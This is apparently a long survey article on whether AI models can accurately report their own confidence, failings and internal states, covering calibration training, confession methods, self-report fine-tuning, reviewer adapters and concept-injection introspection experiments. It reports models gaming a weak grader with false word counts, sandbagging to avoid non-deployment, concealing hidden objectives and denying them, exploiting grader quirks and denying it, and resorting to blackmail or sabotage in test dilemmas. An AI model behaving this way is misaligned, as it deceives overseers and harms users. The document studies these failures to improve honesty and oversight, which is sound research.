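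After training, Qwen3-4B's choices about which maths problems to delegate are already good enough to be useful. Sending those problems to a much larger model raised combined accuracy from 69% to 80%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 72%.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

These results show that training can make confidence more informative, but they don't show what the model has learned. It could have learned to recognise its errors, or just to notice when it is undecided. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to tell these apart by training ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

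They compared the trained confidence with two properties of each model's answers. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whether or not they were concentrated on the right option:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities / log of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if another one is.

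Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from the training set. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because for the second, Yax and colleagues used a simple formula to read confidence from the models' internal activity instead of asking for it in words.

After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. Confidence was high on questions the model nearly always got right, but it also remained high on many that the model nearly always got wrong by choosing the same wrong option, so a plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. The model never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, although it did worse than that on many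 questions.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The held-out problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, while the training set included harder multiplications and easy additions. The model's confidence correlated more closely with its accuracy (0.99) than with its consistency (0.84). So it could learn which problems it would get wrong even when its answers were consistent, provided the test problems resembled its training problems.

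To test whether similarity was the cause, Yax and colleagues ran every trained model on every question set. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on every question set. The less an individual question resembled the training questions in meaning, the closer confidence came to consistency instead of accuracy.

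One explanation for the difference between the two signals is that consistency is a property of the model's own state and is available for any question, whereas accuracy has to be learned from results, much as an outside observer would learn it. What the model learns about its accuracy applies only to similar questions. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may hold it as firmly as a fact, in which case its internal state may contain no sign of the error.

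### How much of this transfers?

Wu and colleagues make a stronger claim about transfer. They trained a model only on mathematics, tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions, and concluded that calibration is a "meta-skill" that models can carry to new subjects. The AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and its smoothed calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

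Some ability to discriminate did transfer, in that the model gave its wrong answers somewhat less confidence than its right ones, but it was still badly overconfident. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its Brier score was 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Always stating 5.8% would have scored about 0.05. On 100 very hard maths problems that were closer to its training, its AUROC was 0.90, well above GPT-5's 0.71.

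Yang and colleagues report more encouraging results. On a new maths benchmark, Qwen3-4B attempted 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. Training on maths alone also raised Qwen3-1.7B's macro F1 on programming problems from 0.36 to 0.64, though the initial score was low because the untrained model attempted every problem.

They also checked whether the models had merely learned which problems are hard for any AI system. On programming problems, the models' choices still correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for those of another model, OLMoE. Their choices' correlation with OLMoE's success rates, after controlling for their own, was at most 0.09. This looks like the kind of self-knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar found almost no sign of when they asked untrained models to predict their own conduct. But OLMoE alone is a weaker control than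 the average of many other models, which Blandfort and Pawar used.

Consistency could explain much of this transfer. Right answers tend to be more consistent than wrong ones, so a model that had learned only to estimate its own consistency would distinguish fairly well between unfamiliar questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. Its choices would also match its own successes better than another model's, because consistency differs between models. On the maths problems where Qwen3-4B's trained choice scored 0.80, measuring agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78. The trained choice takes much less compute because the model makes it without solving the problem, but it doesn't necessarily contain much more information than the agreement measure.

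The evidence for this explanation has limits. Yax and colleagues tested recall without a chain of thought, and a model that reasons before stating its confidence might notice errors it would miss in a single step. All the training experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), which is small by current standards. A large developer could also train on so many kinds of tasks that most users' questions resemble something in the training set. But it would need the correct answers to all the training questions, so the calibration would depend on external checks made in advance.

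A test of transfer could separate the two explanations by sorting a model's wrong answers by how often it repeats them. If training has taught the model to recognise its errors, its confidence should be low even on wrong answers it gives every time. If the model has only learned to base its confidence on how consistently it gives an answer, its confidence in those repeated errors will be about as high as in its right answers. A user who asks the question again will then get the same error with the same confidence.

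## Can training make models admit their own failings?

A model that is fully confident in a wrong answer can't admit the error. But many false self-reports concern facts that may be available to the model, such as which files it opened or whether it gamed a test. Researchers have tried to train models to admit these failings.

### A second output, rewarded only for honesty

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's confession method. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts. Another language model grades the report for honesty alone. That grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that got a high score by cheating can confess and keep the score.

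Grading confessions separately from the main answer removes the penalty for admitting a failing. In the earlier example of the skipped files, which had no separate confession, an honest agent scored lower than one that lied successfully. But even with separate grades, a false claim in the main answer still scores as well as before, and a user who reads only that answer is no better off. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misconduct but do not prevent it.

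A model that can fool the first grader might also fool the second. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. It earns more by cheating. Now it has to confess, and a false denial also succeeds half the time. With 1 point for a report that the grader accepts, the expected rewards are

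reward for denying = 0.5

reward for admitting = chance that the grader can verify the admission

The model does better by admitting that it cheated whenever that chance is above 50%. The chance should often be much higher, since the model only has to show how it tricked the test, and the grader only has to check that specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. This argument depends on the model being able to identify its own cheating and on the grader having no preference for reports of good conduct.

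OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak grader, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence whatever its true length. One letter began "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly. (12)", which is 11 words. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the wrong counts in the answers, but the model admitted more of them in its confessions, and in the end nearly all. The confessions were also accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to admit fault every time. However, OpenAI did not repeat the training without rewarding confessions, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from that reward.

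### What confession training changed

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training, using kinds of misconduct that the training had not covered. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most of its reports were already correct. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed an objective because of the misconduct, and less often said it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened.

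Confessions got worse on one test, of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model reads that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most cases counted as failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But someone measuring the model's ability needs to know the motive, because without it the wrong answers look like ignorance.

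Confessions failed more often when the model had misunderstood the task than when it had knowingly broken the rules. The argument for confessions predicts this, because a model that doesn't know it has failed can't easily admit it. Confession training is therefore better suited to an agent that claims to have read files it never opened than to one that sincerely overestimates its chances of fixing a bug.

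This finding also makes it doubtful that the training improved honesty. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in the untrained model's confessions too, and found none. If the model was not lying before training, its confessions probably improved for another reason, such as a more thorough search for faults. The model is less likely to have simply learned what the grader rewards, because the researchers judged the tests with different instructions from those used in training. More thorough confessions are useful whatever the cause, but an experiment can show a gain in honesty only if it starts with a model that gives false reports.

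### Learning honesty from small errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) first gave GPT-4.1 a task along with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. As a tutor, for example, it had to get the user to reveal an email address. As a travel planner, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When Li and colleagues asked it afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it denied having one every time.

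They then trained it on something much simpler. In each of 770 short conversations, the assistant answers a school-level factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant says so honestly. Half the answers are wrong. Li and colleagues call this self-report fine-tuning. To score the interrogations, they used the F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

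The F1 score combines recall, the share of agents with a hidden objective that admit to having one, and precision, the share of admissions that are true. It rose from 0 before the training to 0.98 after. Agents without a hidden objective almost never claimed to have one. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. The trained model still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as the original did, so only its reports had changed.

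Training on the admissions alone worked much less well. In the main experiment, the model learned both to give the wrong answers and to admit them. When Li and colleagues instead put the wrong answers into the conversation and trained only the admissions, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and questioning recovered no details on any of the four. The likely reason is that the original model already judged planted answers almost perfectly, so the training had little dishonesty to correct. Training a model only to give wrong answers created some dishonesty, reducing how often it judged its answers correctly from 99% to 72%.

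Another experiment used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call that answer false mostly removed the improvement on hidden objectives. Training it to call the answer true, as it seemed to believe, restored much of it. Self-report fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a model to say what it believes, which exposes lies but does not correct sincere overestimates.

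Some of the admissions may reflect disobedience instead of honesty. The order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, and after the training the model followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the result but was not the main cause. The model could also read its objectives in the prompt. A goal it had picked up in training might be harder for it to describe.

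Researchers at Anthropic tried similar training on models that they had taught to lie about particular facts, among other cases. Honest answers on subjects outside the training rose from 27% to 52% on average. They also tried to create a section of the output that would always be honest, an idea close to confessions. None of these attempts did better than training the assistant to be honest in general and then asking it to use that section.

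### A reporter that can be switched off

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra connection strengths that developers can turn on and off. The model answers the user with the adapter off. The developer then turns it on and inserts a prompt, such as a notice that the model is under investigation. The model reviews its answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. Because the adapter is off when the model answers users, and the developer deletes the review before the conversation continues, neither the training nor the review can affect how the model treats users.

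To make training examples, Dietz and colleagues gave a model the same task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. A stronger model saw both answers and knew which prompt had produced each, so its reviews could describe influences that someone who read only one answer would miss. These reviews became the training targets.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its grader and to deny doing so. One quirk was to score answers higher if they mentioned the populations of countries. Half the answers in the test exploited a quirk.

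| Reviewer | Exploits flagged | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The altered model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% accuracy with a baseline near zero, but that baseline is the share of exploits the model admitted. The model's overall accuracy was 50%, because it approved every answer. The ordinary Llama is a more informative comparison, but it lacked both the review training and any knowledge of the quirks. Giving it the same review training would show how much of the reporter's accuracy comes from its own knowledge of the quirks. The reporter's written reviews are good evidence that it has such knowledge, because they often named the invented quirk behind an answer even though the review training never mentioned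 those quirks.

The reporter did very badly at spotting invented statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, which resembles OpenAI's finding about confusion. This failure is serious because a made-up figure is a common way for an answer to look better supported than it is.

The adapter avoids the side effects of self-report fine-tuning, but it leaves an agent's message to the user as misleading as it was, and somebody has to run the review and act on it. The review can also be manipulated. An automated attacker that targeted it directly needed about four attempts on average to get a passing verdict on harmful output, although a short addition to the prompt stopped the attacks on one of the two models tested.

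### Admissions that nobody rewards

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how a model's habit of admitting failure is affected by later reinforcement learning that rewards only success. They started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that already reported many of its failures. They then rewarded it only for solving arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target.

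They ran this training 20 times with different random seeds. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The average was 62.8%, down from 67.7% before reinforcement learning, though half the runs ended above the starting rate. So whether the training made a model more or less likely to admit its failures depended largely on chance. Splitting the same calculations into batches of different sizes changes only how the computer rounds its numbers, yet doing so moved the admission rate between 18.6% and 84.8%.

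The same thing happened with a harmless phrase. When the starting examples contained "Thanks for the question" with no rule for its use, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, the model followed the rule perfectly to the end in 19 of 20 runs. This fits Smyth and colleagues' suggestion that agents overclaim partly because their training never separated finishing a task from reporting that they had finished.

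Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The small models became worse at the tasks, by about 8 percentage points on a second kind of puzzle. With the penalty, a larger 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better at the puzzles, and the share of its failures that it falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%. Rewarding admissions directly is simpler, but it works only while the model still sometimes makes them, because reinforcement learning cannot reward an output that never appears.

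The models are small, and a few from other families showed no such spread, so the instability may not affect every developer. Where it does, a good result from one training run is weak evidence of how the next model trained the same way will turn out.

### Training on a model's own record

A model has to know that it has a tendency, such as giving in to pressure, before it can admit it. Training might supply that knowledge. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses. Each model predicted its own responses better than a different model trained on the same record of its behaviour. The researchers took this as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

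Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with 30,000 examples. Each contained a prompt and a question about the model's own reply to it, such as what the second word would be. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. But the correlation between the model's descriptions of its general conduct and its behaviour barely changed, rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

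Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models to predict their own general tendencies. They had measured how each model answered yes-or-no questions about its behaviour and views in 151 categories. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 like them the model would answer with "Yes". They then tested whether each model could predict, in categories it had not trained on, how much more readily it endorsed a behaviour when "Yes" was the endorsing answer than when "No" was. This gap differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI helps little in predicting it. All four models improved; for example, the correlation rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B, and from −0.17 to about 0.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

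The training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Gemma's gap moved by 5 percentage points on average, but Llama's moved by 27, so the trained Llama's self-reports partly described its behaviour before training. A fair test must therefore measure behaviour again after training.

Little of the improvement carried over to other kinds of behaviour. On decisions such as loans and parole, Gemma's self-reports became much more accurate, with correlation rising by 0.41. But training had also made Gemma more typical, so the average behaviour of other models predicted Gemma's better, by 0.12, which leaves a gain of 0.29 in self-knowledge. The other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14 on the same measure, and there was no consistent gain on factual knowledge or on giving in to users.

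Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation. When a model predicts its next reply, the computation that would produce that reply may already contain the information it needs, and training only has to connect that information to the output. No single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations, so training can only teach the rate as a fact, much as it would teach a fact about another model.

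### Changing the conduct to fit the claim

A developer can also make a model's self-reports more accurate by training it to behave as it says it does. For example, if a model says it would never blackmail anyone but sometimes does, the developer can train it not to.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* with the Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in invented dilemmas. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved. Training set sizes are given in tokens.

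| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped little, and adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice set, in which the assistant only advises users and never faces the dilemma itself, matched the best result with a small fraction of the data. It also improved conduct in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which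 had no such training. Training on cases like those in the test can therefore make a model's claim "I would not blackmail anyone" true in the test while a broader claim to good conduct stays false. It also removes the bad test result that would have warned the developer.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models whose answers to open questions about their values were closer to the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training improved both their claims and their conduct. But the models still gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and so did Opus 4.5. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI it was playing was not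 called Claude.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from early experiments with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The bad examples made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In realistic chats and agent tasks, the kind of document the model was trained on made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but they tested this with tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The two studies also used different documents and models, so their results may not conflict.

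Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After training, a general claim such as "I would not give in to pressure" may therefore be true in the situations the developer thought to include but no more reliable than before in others.

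## Can a model observe its own internal states?

An agent's log records what the agent did, but not whether it doubted an answer or meant to cheat. A model that could read such states directly would have privileged access to them. Models often talk as though they can, but their training text is full of people describing their own minds, so this talk alone is weak evidence of privileged access. Researchers have therefore begun to alter a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too.

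### Four conditions for an introspective report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. A model that claims to know a fact it doesn't know fails this condition.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may say this only because training taught it the phrase.
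- **Internality.** The state must influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that a user has tricked into breaking its rules may realise this from its own odd replies, but any reader could do the same.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate the concept of love and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulated concept then supplies the word "love". The model need not have registered anything about its own state before that word appeared.

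Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly, but the experiments offer indirect evidence for it. Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought, and a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

### Concept injection

As a model processes text, each token passes through a stack of layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. Concept injection adds a known concept to these activations:

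1. Ask the model to "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average, which leaves a pattern for dust.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so in some trials.
3. Add the pattern at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply: new activations = old activations + strength × pattern.
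4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before writing the concept's name, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and neither reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% is close to a best case because it comes from the most effective layer and strength. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The models did much worse without the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the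 injected concept.

Another experiment tested whether a model can recognize which words it intended to say. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had intended that word. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. It did so less often if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, and it sometimes invented a reason for having said the word. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check its words against earlier activations that represent what it was about to say, and altering those activations can make it accept a word it didn't produce.

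It is unclear whether later models are better at noticing injections. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials. But the researchers had begun the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so it only had to supply the name. This result is therefore not comparable with the 20% figure. When nothing was injected, the model's most likely answer was "elephant".

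The same study suggests that a model can report only a small part of its internal state. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's pattern into two parts. The first was made of patterns that tend to make the model say particular words, now or later, and the second was the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, yet injecting it alone often led the model to report the concept. Injecting the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength. Some difference was to be expected, because the researchers had defined the first part by its effect on the model's words.

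### Noticing without naming

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, and scored noticing and naming separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with the smaller Gemma 3 27B. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B.

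| | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | 0% |

The first two rows show results from the best layer for each measure. Lindsey counted only answers that gave a correct name, so the 20% for Claude corresponds to the second column of figures.

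When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both large models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had faintly perceived the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names came later, after as many as 43 words on average. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen noticed the injection almost as often but named the right concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer.

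Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then infer or invent what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour with plausible theories. A model's report of an intrusive thought about apples is some evidence of a disturbance, but very little evidence that the disturbance had to do with apples.

### How the report forms inside the network

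Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's ability to detect disturbances in its internal states to two groups of features. One group, which they call gates, pushes the answer towards "No" by default. The other group, the evidence carriers, responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the gates, which allows a "Yes". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked the model to say which, if any. On average, the models located 44% to 66% of the injections, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten positions, but the researchers had kept only the concepts that each model located best. One small group of components influenced whether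 the model reported a change, and another helped select the position.

The ability to notice injections seems to emerge during post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on good answers, it still could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, but it could after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

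Post-training also seems to make models deny what they detect, perhaps because it trains them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, the share of injections it reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B early in a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The model nearly always answered "no", but some of its later layers favoured "yes" before the last few layers reversed this. After the model read a document explaining how introspection might work, its probability of saying "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms stayed below 1%. The same document cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so its effect depends on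 the model.

A denial from such a model is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that half of 1,000 trials contain an injection. Ordinary Gemma reports 54 of the 500 injections and denies the other 446, and it also answers "no" in all 500 trials without one. The chance that a trial had an injection, given that Gemma denied it, is

446 / (446 + 500) = 47%

That is barely below the 50% chance before anyone asked. With the refusal pattern removed, a denial lowers the chance to 28%.

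### Does the report come from self-observation?

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) concludes that this confounds yes-or-no tests in small models, and uses control questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias in Qwen3-235B, but more when the control question resembled the original one. At one setting, the injected model said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often, so bias does not explain the whole effect, though it may inflate the rate. Zou and colleagues' task is less exposed to this problem because a tendency to say "yes" does not help a model choose among ten positions.

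The models might also be detecting that something is odd without detecting that their activations have been altered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the options also included a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection.

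These results show that the models are poor at identifying the source of a disturbance, but they may still have access to the disturbance itself. A person may notice feeling dizzy without knowing the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor of internal states could fail to identify their source. Their more basic objection is that even perfect detection would not prove self-observation. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, without representing anything about the model's thoughts. Zou and colleagues disagree that detecting anomalies is an alternative to introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the resulting report meets Lindsey's conditions.

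For someone deciding whether to trust a self-report, its reliability matters more than whether its mechanism counts as "introspection". But the mechanism affects how far that reliability extends. A mechanism that detects unusual activity might respond to an injected concept but miss ordinary overconfidence, which may not involve unusual activity.

### What models know about their own language

Injections put something foreign into a model. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, instead asked whether models can report something they already have, their knowledge of grammar and of which words are likely to come next. In the grammar test, each item was a pair of similar sentences, only one of them grammatical. A model's own preference between the sentences follows from the probabilities it gives them:

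direct preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigns to sentences with its answers to questions such as which sentence is better English. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start.

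Across 21 open models, they found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's preferences, and a model's answers had no additional advantage in predicting its own. The models' answers were mostly right, so they had understood the questions, but they seem to have relied on general knowledge of grammar, much as models in Blandfort and Pawar's study described AI assistants in general when asked about their own conduct. The result does not rule out privileged access in newer models or on other subjects, because the models tested are from 2024 or earlier and general knowledge is enough to answer many questions about grammar.

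### A state that changes behaviour and goes unreported

The concepts in most injection tests, such as dust or bread, have little to do with how a model behaves. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) instead used a pattern that can lead models to harm users. Other researchers had found this pattern in open models by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. They called it a pain direction, but neither the name nor Ferrara's tests show that a model feels anything.

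Ferrara injected this pattern into Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. As a control, Ferrara showed each model the same conversation, including its altered answer, without injecting the pattern. A model that did no better with the pattern than without it could have answered Ferrara's question from the text alone.

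Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never identified pain more often than the text alone allowed. Yet the pain pattern strongly affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain pattern and 29% under a sadness pattern.

The information was still present when the models answered. A simple classifier applied to their activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After a little extra training, the three models could also name the injected emotions correctly in nearly every new task, but this skill barely extended to states left out of the training.

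Asking while the pattern was still active did not help either. At about the strength used in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgments of a neutral passage written by someone else. The pattern affected what Llama said about emotion in general, so a correct word in a self-report is weak evidence of self-observation.

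"Pain" may be the wrong word for the pattern, since under its influence Llama wrote about guilt and worthlessness but never about physical pain. A wrong label could explain why the models chose another emotion, but not why they mostly answered that nothing had changed. When unaltered copies of the models read the answers written at the higher strength as if someone else had written them, they recognised pain in 15% to 79% of cases. A reader could therefore see in the text what the model did not report about itself. All three models are much less capable than Claude Opus 4, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

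### From momentary states to claims about ability and values

Concept injection tests whether a model can report what is active in its network at a given moment, but most overclaims about ability or values are about how the model will do on future attempts or how it behaves across many situations. Lindsey makes the same distinction, using "introspection" only for access to internal states and "self-modelling" for knowledge of how one would behave. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own replies predicted their own sycophancy no better than other models did.

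Models may still be able to report some of their lasting traits. Lindsey describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then state those weights without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues point out that such reports may draw on stored knowledge rather than observation at the time. Accurate stored knowledge would be just as useful for correcting an overclaim. But these weights came from training designed for the experiment. The models in Freedman and Toni's study had no such training, and they sometimes misstated the main influence on their choices.

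Access to momentary states could be more useful for judging a single answer. A model that detected two conflicting answers forming could lower its stated confidence, though this would not help with firmly held misconceptions. The signal could also be misleading. Lindsey cites earlier work in which the mechanism that identified a person or thing as familiar was separate from the one that retrieved facts about it. A familiar name could then make a model confident about facts it doesn't have.

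A model that could report its intentions might also reveal why it had skipped a file or deliberately failed a test. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in the internal activity of a model trained to write malicious code, but they used their own instrument rather than the model's reports. In Ferrara's experiments, too, an external classifier detected states that the models failed to report. That classifier had learned from examples in which the researcher already knew the state, and nobody has comparable labels for every intention or doubt a model might have.

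## Which errors can no self-report remove?

Better training or more capable models might reduce most of the errors described so far. But six arguments from statistics, logic and philosophy suggest that some errors would remain no matter how good the training is. Real models only partly meet the premises of these arguments, so most of the arguments limit self-reports less than they first seem to.

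### A coherent forecaster cannot doubt its own calibration

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and knows whether it rained on every earlier day. The forecaster is coherent, which means his probabilities obey the laws of probability and take account of everything he has learned. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain he will be well calibrated in the long run.

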